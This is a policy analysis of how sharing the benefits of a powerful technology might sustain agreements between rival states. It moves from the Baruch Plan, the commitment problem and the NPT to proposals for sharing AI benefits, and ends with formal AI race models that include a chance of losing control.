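The consultants who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report seem to have believed their plan could work. Historians are less sure that the people who took over from them did. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch's plan was propaganda from the start. Most of the historians they draw on think Baruch offered as much as he thought the United States could safely give. He was content with no deal, which would leave the United States ahead, so he did not try hard for a compromise.

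Truman's intentions are harder to establish. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think he began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. But by mid-1946 he had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that both governments were by then negotiating mainly for propaganda, and that the Soviets also hoped to learn about the American program.

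The evidence about Stalin is thinner, but it suggests he would have refused. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Soviet papers in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the American one.

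If Gromyko was right, bad faith is hard to separate from distrust. A government that expects its rival to keep the bomb has no reason to negotiate sincerely, even if it would prefer that neither had one. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. They think few changes might have saved them, including less conflict over Europe and Asia, or a Soviet Union as strong as the United States in both conventional and nuclear weapons. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

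### The commitment problem

War destroys things of value, so two rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A would win a war against B 80 percent of the time, and each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the value in dispute. After those losses, A can expect 0.7 of the value from war and B can expect 0.1. Any settlement that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than war. Fearon asked what could stop rational governments from reaching one.

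One of his answers is the commitment problem. If B is growing stronger, A may need B to hold back later in exchange for A's restraint now. But by then B will be able to demand more. A foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage. Scholars call this preventive war.

In Fearon's account, A fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, even if it doesn't expect B to attack. Neither side has to be greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the Gulf's oil could have driven a hard bargain with countries that depended on that oil. He also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks German fear of Russia's growing army made Berlin more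 willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that this fear alone was enough to cause the war.

Agreement is harder to reach when the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Atomic plants and knowledge were also a source of power, since whatever helped a country use atomic energy peacefully could bring it closer to a bomb.

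Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. Peace saves what fighting would destroy, and the two sides can divide this saving between them. Bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the saving is worth. If Δ is the fall in the leader's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the total that war destroys, then governments that care enough about the future will fight when

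Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys an eighth of everything, a fall of about 14 percentage points is enough.

### When tomorrow's pie is larger

In Powell's model, states divide a pie of the same size in every period. People hope AI will make the pie grow enormously, and a two-period example shows what difference this growth makes. The pie has size 1 today and size G tomorrow. State A is the leader and state B is catching up.

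If A goes to war today, it has a 0.8 chance of winning both pies. It loses 0.1 of each by fighting, so war is worth 0.7 × (1 + G) to A. If A waits, its chance of winning a war tomorrow falls to 0.6, and that war would be worth 0.5 of tomorrow's pie after the same loss. B will then offer A 0.5 of tomorrow's pie, just enough to stop it from fighting. To make up for this, B can give A at most all of today's pie, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.5G to A.

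| Tomorrow's pie (G) | Value of war today | Most that peace can offer | Largest fall in A's chance of winning that peace can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 700.7 | 501 | 0.0003 |

When the pie stays the same size, A chooses peace. When it grows tenfold, A chooses war, although peace would now bring it four times as much as before. By waiting, A gives up 0.2 of tomorrow's pie, which is worth 2 if G is 10. Peace gives it only 0.3 more of today's pie than war would. B will be rich enough tomorrow to pay A properly, but today it can offer only a promise to do so. (Some writers hope that AI itself could enforce such promises.)

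The last column shows how far power can shift before peace fails. If the pie stays the same size, A can accept a fall in its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5. If the pie grows tenfold, A can accept a fall only to 0.77. Greater wealth makes each percentage point of future bargaining power more valuable, so the leader has a stronger reason to defend its lead.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that B sets tomorrow's terms and keeps A to its minimum, as the rising state does in Fearon's model. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so B gets only what it could win by fighting. How much this favors peace depends on what war would cost B. If A's cost of 0.1 comes from a war that destroys an eighth of the pie, B could expect 0.35 of tomorrow's pie from fighting, which leaves 0.65 for A. With tenfold growth, peace is then worth 7.5 to A, still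 slightly less than the 7.7 it expects from war. If war would instead cost B a tenth of the whole pie, as it does A, B could expect only 0.3. Peace is then worth 8 to A, and it remains better than war however large the pie becomes. Whether the leader chooses war can therefore depend on how hard it expects its rival to bargain.

The example also assumes that the costs of war grow in proportion to the pie, but fixed costs make little difference. If fighting costs A 0.1 in each period whatever the size of the pie, war with tenfold growth is worth 8.6 to A and peace 6.9, so the gap is still 1.7. Even a far more destructive war may not deter A. If war costs A half of each pie, attacking today is worth only 3.3, but peace is worth only 2, because A's threat to fight tomorrow is also weaker and B can offer A only a tenth of tomorrow's pie.

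War becomes unattractive if it would stop the growth. If fighting today keeps tomorrow's pie at 1, while peace lets it reach 10, war is worth 1.4 and peace is worth 6. Drexler's argument from abundance also depends on war stopping the growth.

Finally, the example treats ten times as much wealth as ten times as good. To relax this, let V be the value to A of winning rather than losing tomorrow's pie, divided by the value to A of winning rather than losing today's. V then replaces G, and A prefers war if V is above 1.5. If value rises with the square root of wealth, tenfold growth gives a V of about 3.2, so A still prefers war.

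Under logarithmic utility, the answer depends on what the loser of a war would keep. If the loser always keeps 1 percent of the pie, the winner always has 100 times as much as the loser, so V stays at 1 and peace is better than war by 1.5 to 1.4 however much the pie grows. But if the loser keeps only 1 percent of today's pie and gets no share of the growth, war and peace are equally good with tenfold growth, and war is better by 2.45 to 2.25 with thousandfold growth. So diminishing returns to wealth can remove the danger, but a leader who expects defeat to mean exclusion from the new wealth may still fight to avoid being excluded.

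### Smaller steps and shared sources of power

Fearon points out that a rising state may have good reason to limit its own strength, because this can save it from attack. European powers that gained territory once did something similar by letting their rivals take some as compensation. The Atomic Development Authority would have applied the idea to nuclear technology. If neither country owned the means of making bombs, neither could use them to demand more later. The Authority might have prevented a dangerous shift in power once it was running, but the two governments would first have had to get through the years in which it took over.

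Powell also examines a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that affects who would win a war. They never fight as long as each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a concession shifts the balance suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell finds that this shift has to be fairly large. For example, if war would destroy an eighth of the total value at stake, the chance of victory must jump by at least 14 percentage points.

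This supports proceeding by stages, but only if negotiators can make each stage small. Publishing basic science would have changed the balance between Washington and Moscow very little. But any plan for control also had to include at least one step that could have changed it a great deal, such as revealing the location of every Soviet plant or destroying the last American bomb.

### Why the United States did not attack

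In the late 1940s the United States was a leader about to lose its advantage, and some people drew the conclusion the theory predicts. Several American generals favored using force before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants destroyed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, called for threats of war.

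Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Truman never acted on this advice. The public was tired of war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about where to drop them. American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb.

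The last reason fits the two-period example, because a leader that does not expect its chance of winning to fall has no motive for preventive war. But officials who expected a long monopoly also saw little need to trade it away. Better intelligence might have made Washington more willing to compromise or to attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have made a strike more likely.

A leader may also tire of paying for deterrence. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. In the two-period example, if A has to spend a tenth of each pie on deterrence, peace is worth only 1.3 and war is worth 1.4, so war becomes the better choice even if the pie doesn't grow and A loses no further power.

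### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the episode because a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history seriously considered giving it up, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. Stimson and Byrnes, two of the officials who helped start the process, were leaving office or had lost influence, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among people in that position. But support for radical plans can disappear quickly. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring sharply reduced American enthusiasm for international control.

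They also warn against relying on a single case. AI looks harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies develop most of it, many more people understand how it works, and nuclear tests and supplies are easier to monitor. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Partial measures would require less of each side at each step, which is an advantage if agreements fail because of large shifts in power.

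Other differences favor cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than in 1946 and that the powers knew more about each other. AI was also already earning money around the world, so an offer to share it would be worth more than Baruch's offer of tracers and research reactors. But the prospect of much larger gains later also gives the leader more to lose by falling behind. With nuclear weapons, falling behind mattered less once each side could retaliate after a first strike. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage.

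## Atoms for Peace and the plans to repeat it with AI

By 1953 the Soviet Union had its own atomic bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. In his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations*, President Eisenhower (1953) proposed a far more modest plan than the Baruch Plan. The nuclear powers would each give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in countries short of power.

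Eisenhower said the Soviet Union had to take part. He expected the first contributions to be small, and he thought the plan's great virtue was that it could begin without a worldwide inspection system. He also hoped it would start to reduce the stockpiles.

A gift to the whole world can still widen the giver's lead over a rival. Suppose the United States had 1,000 units of bomb material and the Soviet Union had 100. If the Americans gave 60 and the Soviets gave 20, the Americans would look three times as generous, but their lead would grow from 10 to 1 to almost 12 to 1. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, objected that the plan would leave existing bombs in place while power stations produced material for new ones.

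Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, with the Soviet Union as a member, but the superpowers never gave the agency enough nuclear material to affect their arsenals. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 31,000 in 1967. Atoms for Peace had much more effect on countries without the bomb, many of which received reactors, fuel and training.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

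The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, made this help part of a bargain. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help them develop it have a duty to do so. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes this as a system of rewards for giving up nuclear weapons.

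The treaty also commits its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but sets no deadline. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The NPT combined an agreement between the superpowers with an offer to everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few nuclear states, and they worked together to limit the number while still arming against each other. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe this as collusion that made it harder for other states to get nuclear weapons. Neither superpower had to reward the other, because each gained directly when a third country went without the bomb.

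The benefits of Atoms for Peace went to third countries. A power station was useful to Finland or Mexico and did not make either a threat to a superpower. The program is a weak precedent for offering a rival benefits in return for restraint, because the superpowers offered reactors to countries far behind them and never to each other in exchange for fewer bombs.

### Whether civilian aid spread the bomb

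Reactors and trained physicists could also help a country build weapons. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully. In 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion. India had refused to join the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India could not buy sensitive technology from its members until they granted it an exemption in 2008.

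Political scientists have tried to find out whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed, particularly if they faced threats to their security. This was true even of help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. In a later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he reported that the link was especially strong when a country went through an international crisis after receiving aid. A government might accept reactors with no thought of weapons and then, in a crisis, find that it was close to being able to build a bomb.

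Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical aid, which goes largely to developing countries. They found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and reprocessing it after use. The agency that checks whether countries divert nuclear material may therefore have helped some of them toward a bomb.

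*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), a reply to Fuhrmann's article, disputed that ordinary civilian aid was to blame for the spread of nuclear weapons. Kroenig's own research found a link for a much narrower category of aid, which covered bomb designs and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. In all such studies, the aid may be a result of a government's ambition to build a bomb rather than its cause, because a government that secretly wants one has good reason to ask for civilian help.

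Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Fuhrmann, but he asked a different question. He looked only at power reactors, not at research reactors or agreements that led to no construction. (More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements about nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor.) Miller compared how often countries with and without power reactors began weapons programs between 1954 and 2000. The table counts each country once per year, and the numbers of new programs are calculated from his percentages.

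| | Country-years | New weapons programs | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks because it contains only four weapons programs, and one of them, Iran's, began while work on the country's only power reactor had stopped. After controlling for wealth and industry, Miller found that countries with reactors built or under construction had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons program, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Countries with a substantial industrial base had seven times the odds of those without one. Among countries that sought the bomb from 1954 on, four of the nine with a nuclear power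 program got it, compared with three of the eight without one. Miller acknowledges that any effect is hard to detect when events are this rare, so his results are better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

He thinks power reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Foreign suppliers and inspectors can see much of what a country with reactors is doing, so it can hide less than a country without them. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq, partly because its analysts expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology mostly in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its program.

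A country with power reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1978 the United States refused nuclear exports to any country that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992.

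Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right. A supplier cannot take back a physicist's training or the plutonium from a research reactor, but a power station needs fuel and parts for decades. If so, civilian aid was safer when the recipient kept needing more of it than when the supplier lost control of what it had provided. Even training may sometimes have slowed weapons programs. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation often did so in developing countries, because it gave the best scientists the contacts they needed to leave.

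Fuhrmann found in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* that suppliers gave nuclear help largely to strengthen useful relationships. They did not reserve it for the countries that showed the most restraint, and he found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided them. Anyone planning to reward restraint with AI will probably face the same pull toward rewarding friends.

### Resources, access and money

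Proposals for sharing AI also include some things that the giver can take back and others that it cannot. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the options into sharing resources, access or money. A summary of the report by Clare, Manning and Dennis gives examples of each. Several governments could pool computers, as European states pool physics equipment at CERN. Companies could charge less in poorer countries. A global fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world.

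These options differ in ways that would matter if a deal broke down.

| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Could it strengthen a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data and expertise | Only rented computing power | Yes, by helping it build its own advanced AI |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Yes, at any time | To some extent, depending on the model and the limits on its use |
| A model that anyone can download | No | Yes, and users can remove its safeguards |
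| Money | Only future payments | Indirectly, because money can buy chips or weapons |

Givers and recipients prefer different options in this table. A country that hopes to develop its own AI will prefer chips and expertise. A leading state that wants influence will prefer to offer access, because it can threaten to withdraw that access later. Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the drawbacks of benefit sharing, but note that some leading states would see it as an advantage.

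An offer also gives a country little reason to cooperate if that country can get the same thing elsewhere. According to Clare and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. Exporters of nuclear technology had a similar problem, and some of the research Miller cites found that competition between them set off a "race to the bottom" in export standards.

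### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an openly strategic use of AI's benefits. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI by building quickly, securing its chip supply, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use this lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. The coalition's adversaries would become isolated, and would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

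Amodei did not specify exactly what the coalition would share. Access to models on the coalition's own servers would suit his plan best, because the coalition could cut off any country that changed sides. Adversaries would get nothing until they gave in, so the offer would not strengthen them while they were still competing.

The offer closely resembles the nuclear bargain for countries that are far behind, but for China it comes with a threat. Beijing would see the coalition seeking military superiority years before China received any benefits, and would have to trust a much stronger opponent to provide them. This is the commitment problem Fearon described, and it gives a rival reason to resist early. The United States already had the bomb when it made its offer in 1946, whereas Amodei's coalition would still have to win its lead over a competitor that is only months behind.

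### Sharing as the price of an agreement

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats benefits as something to offer in exchange for specific promises. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and that its government can decide how to use what American companies build.

One purpose of sharing the benefits would be to persuade countries to join a coalition on safe AI. Members would regulate their own developers and stop dangerous systems from spreading, and the benefits would make up for the cost of regulation. Justen takes this idea from *Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe. A second purpose would be to protect the American lead, so that American developers could slow down and work on safety without being overtaken. Taiwan, for example, might receive money and protection for supplying chips and supporting export controls.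 Competitors might receive AI tools that are useful mainly for defense, in return for giving up certain high-risk projects and not stealing American models.

Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which he defines as sharing that changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. Letting another country use an American model under supervision is benefit sharing, while giving it the model's weights to run on its own, or a veto over how the United States develops AI, is power sharing. To keep benefit sharing from becoming power sharing, the United States could offer a model one to three generations old, limit it to a field such as health care, make it run slowly, filter its answers or cut off access.

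Such precautions would matter little to a country with no advanced AI of its own, but they would make the offer nearly worthless to China, whose developers probably already have something better than an American model two generations old. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States could later break its word and leave China with little in return. China might even attack American data centers to prevent this. He therefore thinks negotiators should also consider sharing power.

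He suggests several ways to make promises more believable. Both sides could move in small, reversible steps, with China halting its program but not dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. Each side could also deposit something valuable with a third party, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. But, like Forethought, he admits that a decisive strategic advantage would make such penalties useless.

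Rewarding restraint can also backfire. Justen warns that governments that expect a reward for slowing down may first speed up to have more to bargain with. North Korea had already received such an offer because of its weapons program. In 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production, and in return an American-led consortium was to build it power reactors. Construction of the first began only in 2002 and stopped the next year, after the agreement had broken down. North Korea had to start the freeze at once but wait years for the main reward, because the reactors were of no use to it until they were finished.

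### Rewards for not attacking

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, considers a narrower danger, that a state losing the race to AGI might attack its rival's data centers, laboratories or researchers. He describes three ways to discourage such an attack. Defenses can make it less likely to succeed, threats of retaliation can make the attacker expect to end up worse off, and a policy to "reassure and reward" can make peace more attractive.

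If a government expects to lose 50 by letting a rival win the race and 40 by attacking, it will attack. A threat that raised its expected loss from attacking to 60 would stop it, but so would a reward that cut its expected loss from staying at peace to 30. Mueller's example is Japan's desperate decision to go to war in 1941.

The rewards he considers for China include joint AI projects and technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies. The United States could also be more open about its plans, or even leave its AI facilities vulnerable so that China could punish it for breaking a promise. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well, and when neither side would gain much by breaking the agreement. Promises of rewards also need to be credible, because a government can end a trade deal as easily as it can drop a threat. Sharing technology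 is also risky, because it may calm a rival while making it better able to attack.

Mueller does not expect China to welcome American leadership in AI any time soon, and thinks rewards may work better with other countries. Yet his version asks much less of China than Justen's or Amodei's. China could keep developing AI as fast as it liked, as long as it preferred peace to an attack. It may already have that preference, since Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. Amodei's strategy could work against Mueller's, because isolating China would make peace less attractive to it.

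### Does sharing keep the leaders ahead?

Many countries worry less about an AI war than about permanent dependence on the United States or China. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing is likely to strengthen the two leaders, who will use it to win influence, as they do with foreign aid. They see a warning in global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but rarely get a fair share of the pandemic products that result. They want countries with bargaining power, such as India, which was then OpenAI's second-largest market, to demand better terms. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, propose combining a share of AI's profits with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

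The history of the NPT supports their concern. The five recognized nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century later, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Miller's findings make the problem harder to solve, because dependence on foreign suppliers seems to have helped keep customer countries from building bombs. If poorer countries received enough chips and expertise to develop advanced AI on their own, they would be free of the leaders' control, but the leaders could no longer hold them to promises about safety.

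### Whether an offer can move a near-equal rival

An example shows why the same offer can persuade a weak country but not a strong one. Suppose the winner of the AI race gets 100 and the loser gets 10, but a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning and its rival has 40 percent. Racing is then worth about 51 on average to the leader and 37 to the rival. If the rival stops, there is no disaster and the two have 110 to divide.

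The rival will accept any offer above 37 that it trusts completely, and the leader can offer as much as 59. An equal division of 55 each is within this range, but a modest package of aid and access is too small. A small country with a 1 percent chance of winning is much easier to satisfy. It would get about 9 by racing and 10 by letting the leader win, so it should accept almost any offer, even from a leader it hardly trusts.

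Trust matters much more to the near-equal rival, because it gives up a real chance of winning if it stops. Suppose the rival gets 10 if the leader breaks the agreement. If the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that happening, it needs a promise of 64, which is more than the leader will offer. A deal is possible only if the rival is at least 55 percent sure the leader will keep its word.

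Justen's idea of halting a program without dismantling it would help here. If the rival could restart and still get 30 after a betrayal, it would need to be only about 24 percent sure that the leader would keep its word. But if the rival could restart its program quickly, it could also do so in secret, so the leader would want inspections before paying anything.

The example also depends on the danger of disaster. Without it, racing is worth 64 to the leader and 46 to the rival, which add up to the full 110. The leader would then offer at most 46 and the rival would accept no less than 46, so the slightest distrust would prevent a deal.

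## What formal models of the AI race show

Formal models of the AI race derive the value of each outcome from the chance of winning, the prizes for coming first and second, and the chance that rushing causes a disaster. In a payoff table, the author chooses those values directly. The models usually represent shared gains as a larger prize for coming second, so one can calculate how much difference sharing would make.

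### Enmity in the first race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety it has kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing.

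Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader's is 0.3 higher. The laggard can overtake only if its safety level is at least 0.3 below the leader's. If enmity is 1, each team considers defeat as bad as disaster, so the laggard will take any risk that gives it a chance of winning. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6, and if enmity is 0.3, it doesn't have to take any risk. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains would reduce enmity in this sense.

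Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can also increase it. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, this knowledge reduces the danger when teams discover a wide gap, because they compete less, but increases it when they discover they are nearly level, because they cut corners to win. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies the approach to two states, and again treats enmity as one of the main influences on how much risk they take.

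### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that a disaster could be no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. The paper drops that assumption, since human extinction would be worse than defeat.

In one model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. C is the harm that both states suffer if control of superintelligence is lost. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The model's other two quantities are the gap in capability between the states and the uncertainty about who will win.

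In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races is faster, but if it reaches superintelligence first, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. They base this figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of such a disaster. A joint pause removes the risk in the model, but one state still reaches superintelligence first, so even a state that favors pausing has to care what the loser will get.

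They find four possible "worlds".

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe harmony** | Both pause | C is so high that racing isn't worth the danger |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C is high enough to make a joint pause stable, but not to make pausing safe against a rival that races |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | One state is well ahead and C is moderate |
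| **Preemption** | Both race | C is low, especially if the states are nearly level |

### What a guaranteed share changes

The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix can be used to work out an example. Suppose the two states are level, uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale) and C is 1.2. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent. The table shows what a state can expect when the loser gets nothing and when the loser gets 0.3.

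| | Loser gets nothing (W = 1) | Loser gets 0.3 (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Both race | 0.25 | 0.37 |

When the loser gets nothing, a state does better by racing if its rival pauses, so a joint pause collapses. Guaranteeing the loser a payoff of 0.3 makes pausing the better choice. The guarantee adds 0.15 to the value of a joint pause but only about 0.05 to the value of racing alone, because a lone racer rarely loses.

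More generally, a joint pause between evenly matched states is stable if C is above 1.59 when W is 1, and above 0.81 when W is 0.7. Giving the loser a share of less than a third therefore roughly halves the level of danger needed to make a pause stable. If the loser received its share only when it had paused, the threshold would fall further, to 0.37, but someone would have to establish afterward who had raced.

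Sharing the gains doesn't remove the need for trust. Joint racing also stays stable until C reaches 8.9 if the loser gets nothing, or 5.9 if it gets 0.3. In the example with a guaranteed share and C at 1.2, a state should pause only if it is at least 73 percent sure that its rival will pause too. If C is 3 instead, it needs to be only 23 percent sure, compared with 48 percent without the guarantee.

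A guarantee can help even more when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose C is 3 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states paused or both raced. If the loser gets nothing, the laggard races, because it can expect 0.15 from racing against a leader that pauses and only 0.12 from pausing. The leader is so likely to win that it pauses anyway rather than risk a catastrophe. This is the world of subversion. Guaranteeing the loser about an eighth of the prize is enough to make the laggard pause too. Even if the leader pays this out of its winnings, its expected result rises from 0.45 to 0.77. Since the leader pauses whatever its rival does, neither state has to trust the other to pause, though the laggard still has to believe it will be paid.

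These results are sensitive to the assumed chance of losing control. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, level states with W at 1 would need C above 2.9 for a stable pause. Uncertainty matters about as much as sharing. If it doubles, the threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always reaches it, so the parameter actually measures how far luck, rather than speed, decides the winner.

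They also think that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the new government AI safety institutes. This is evidence of more worry, but C measures the danger relative to the prize, and governments may have come to expect a larger prize over the same years.

### What abundance does to W

Because W compares the loser's prize with the winner's, the same formulas can express Drexler's argument from abundance. Suppose the winner takes 90 percent of the world's resources, the loser gets the rest, and both have logarithmic utility. With tenfold growth, W is 0.76, and evenly matched states can sustain a pause if C is above 0.97. With thousandfold growth, W falls to 0.29, and a pause is stable even if C is zero, because the 15 percent chance of losing such a large prize is enough to discourage racing.

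This supports Drexler only if the loser gets its tenth. If the winner keeps all the growth and the loser has only what it had before, W stays at 1 however rich the winner becomes, and C shrinks because the same catastrophe is smaller relative to the prize. Abundance then makes both states more likely to race.

### Two models from RAND

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with fewer quantities. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates. Suppose the first to reach AGI gets 100 points and the second gets 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. The higher chance is worth 24 points, which is 30 percent of the 80-point gap between the prizes. If either country accelerates, both lose points for the added danger.

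If that cost is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, they are in a coordination game, or trust dilemma. At a cost of 15, they race. But if the second prize rises from 20 to 60, the temptation falls from 24 to 12, which is below the cost, and restraint becomes stable. If both prizes instead become ten times as large, the temptation rises to 240, and stable restraint would require a cost above 240.

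That last result depends on treating the danger as a fixed cost. If an accident would destroy the prizes, the danger grows with them, and only the ratio between the prizes matters, not their size. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a link between costs and rewards could change countries' strategies.

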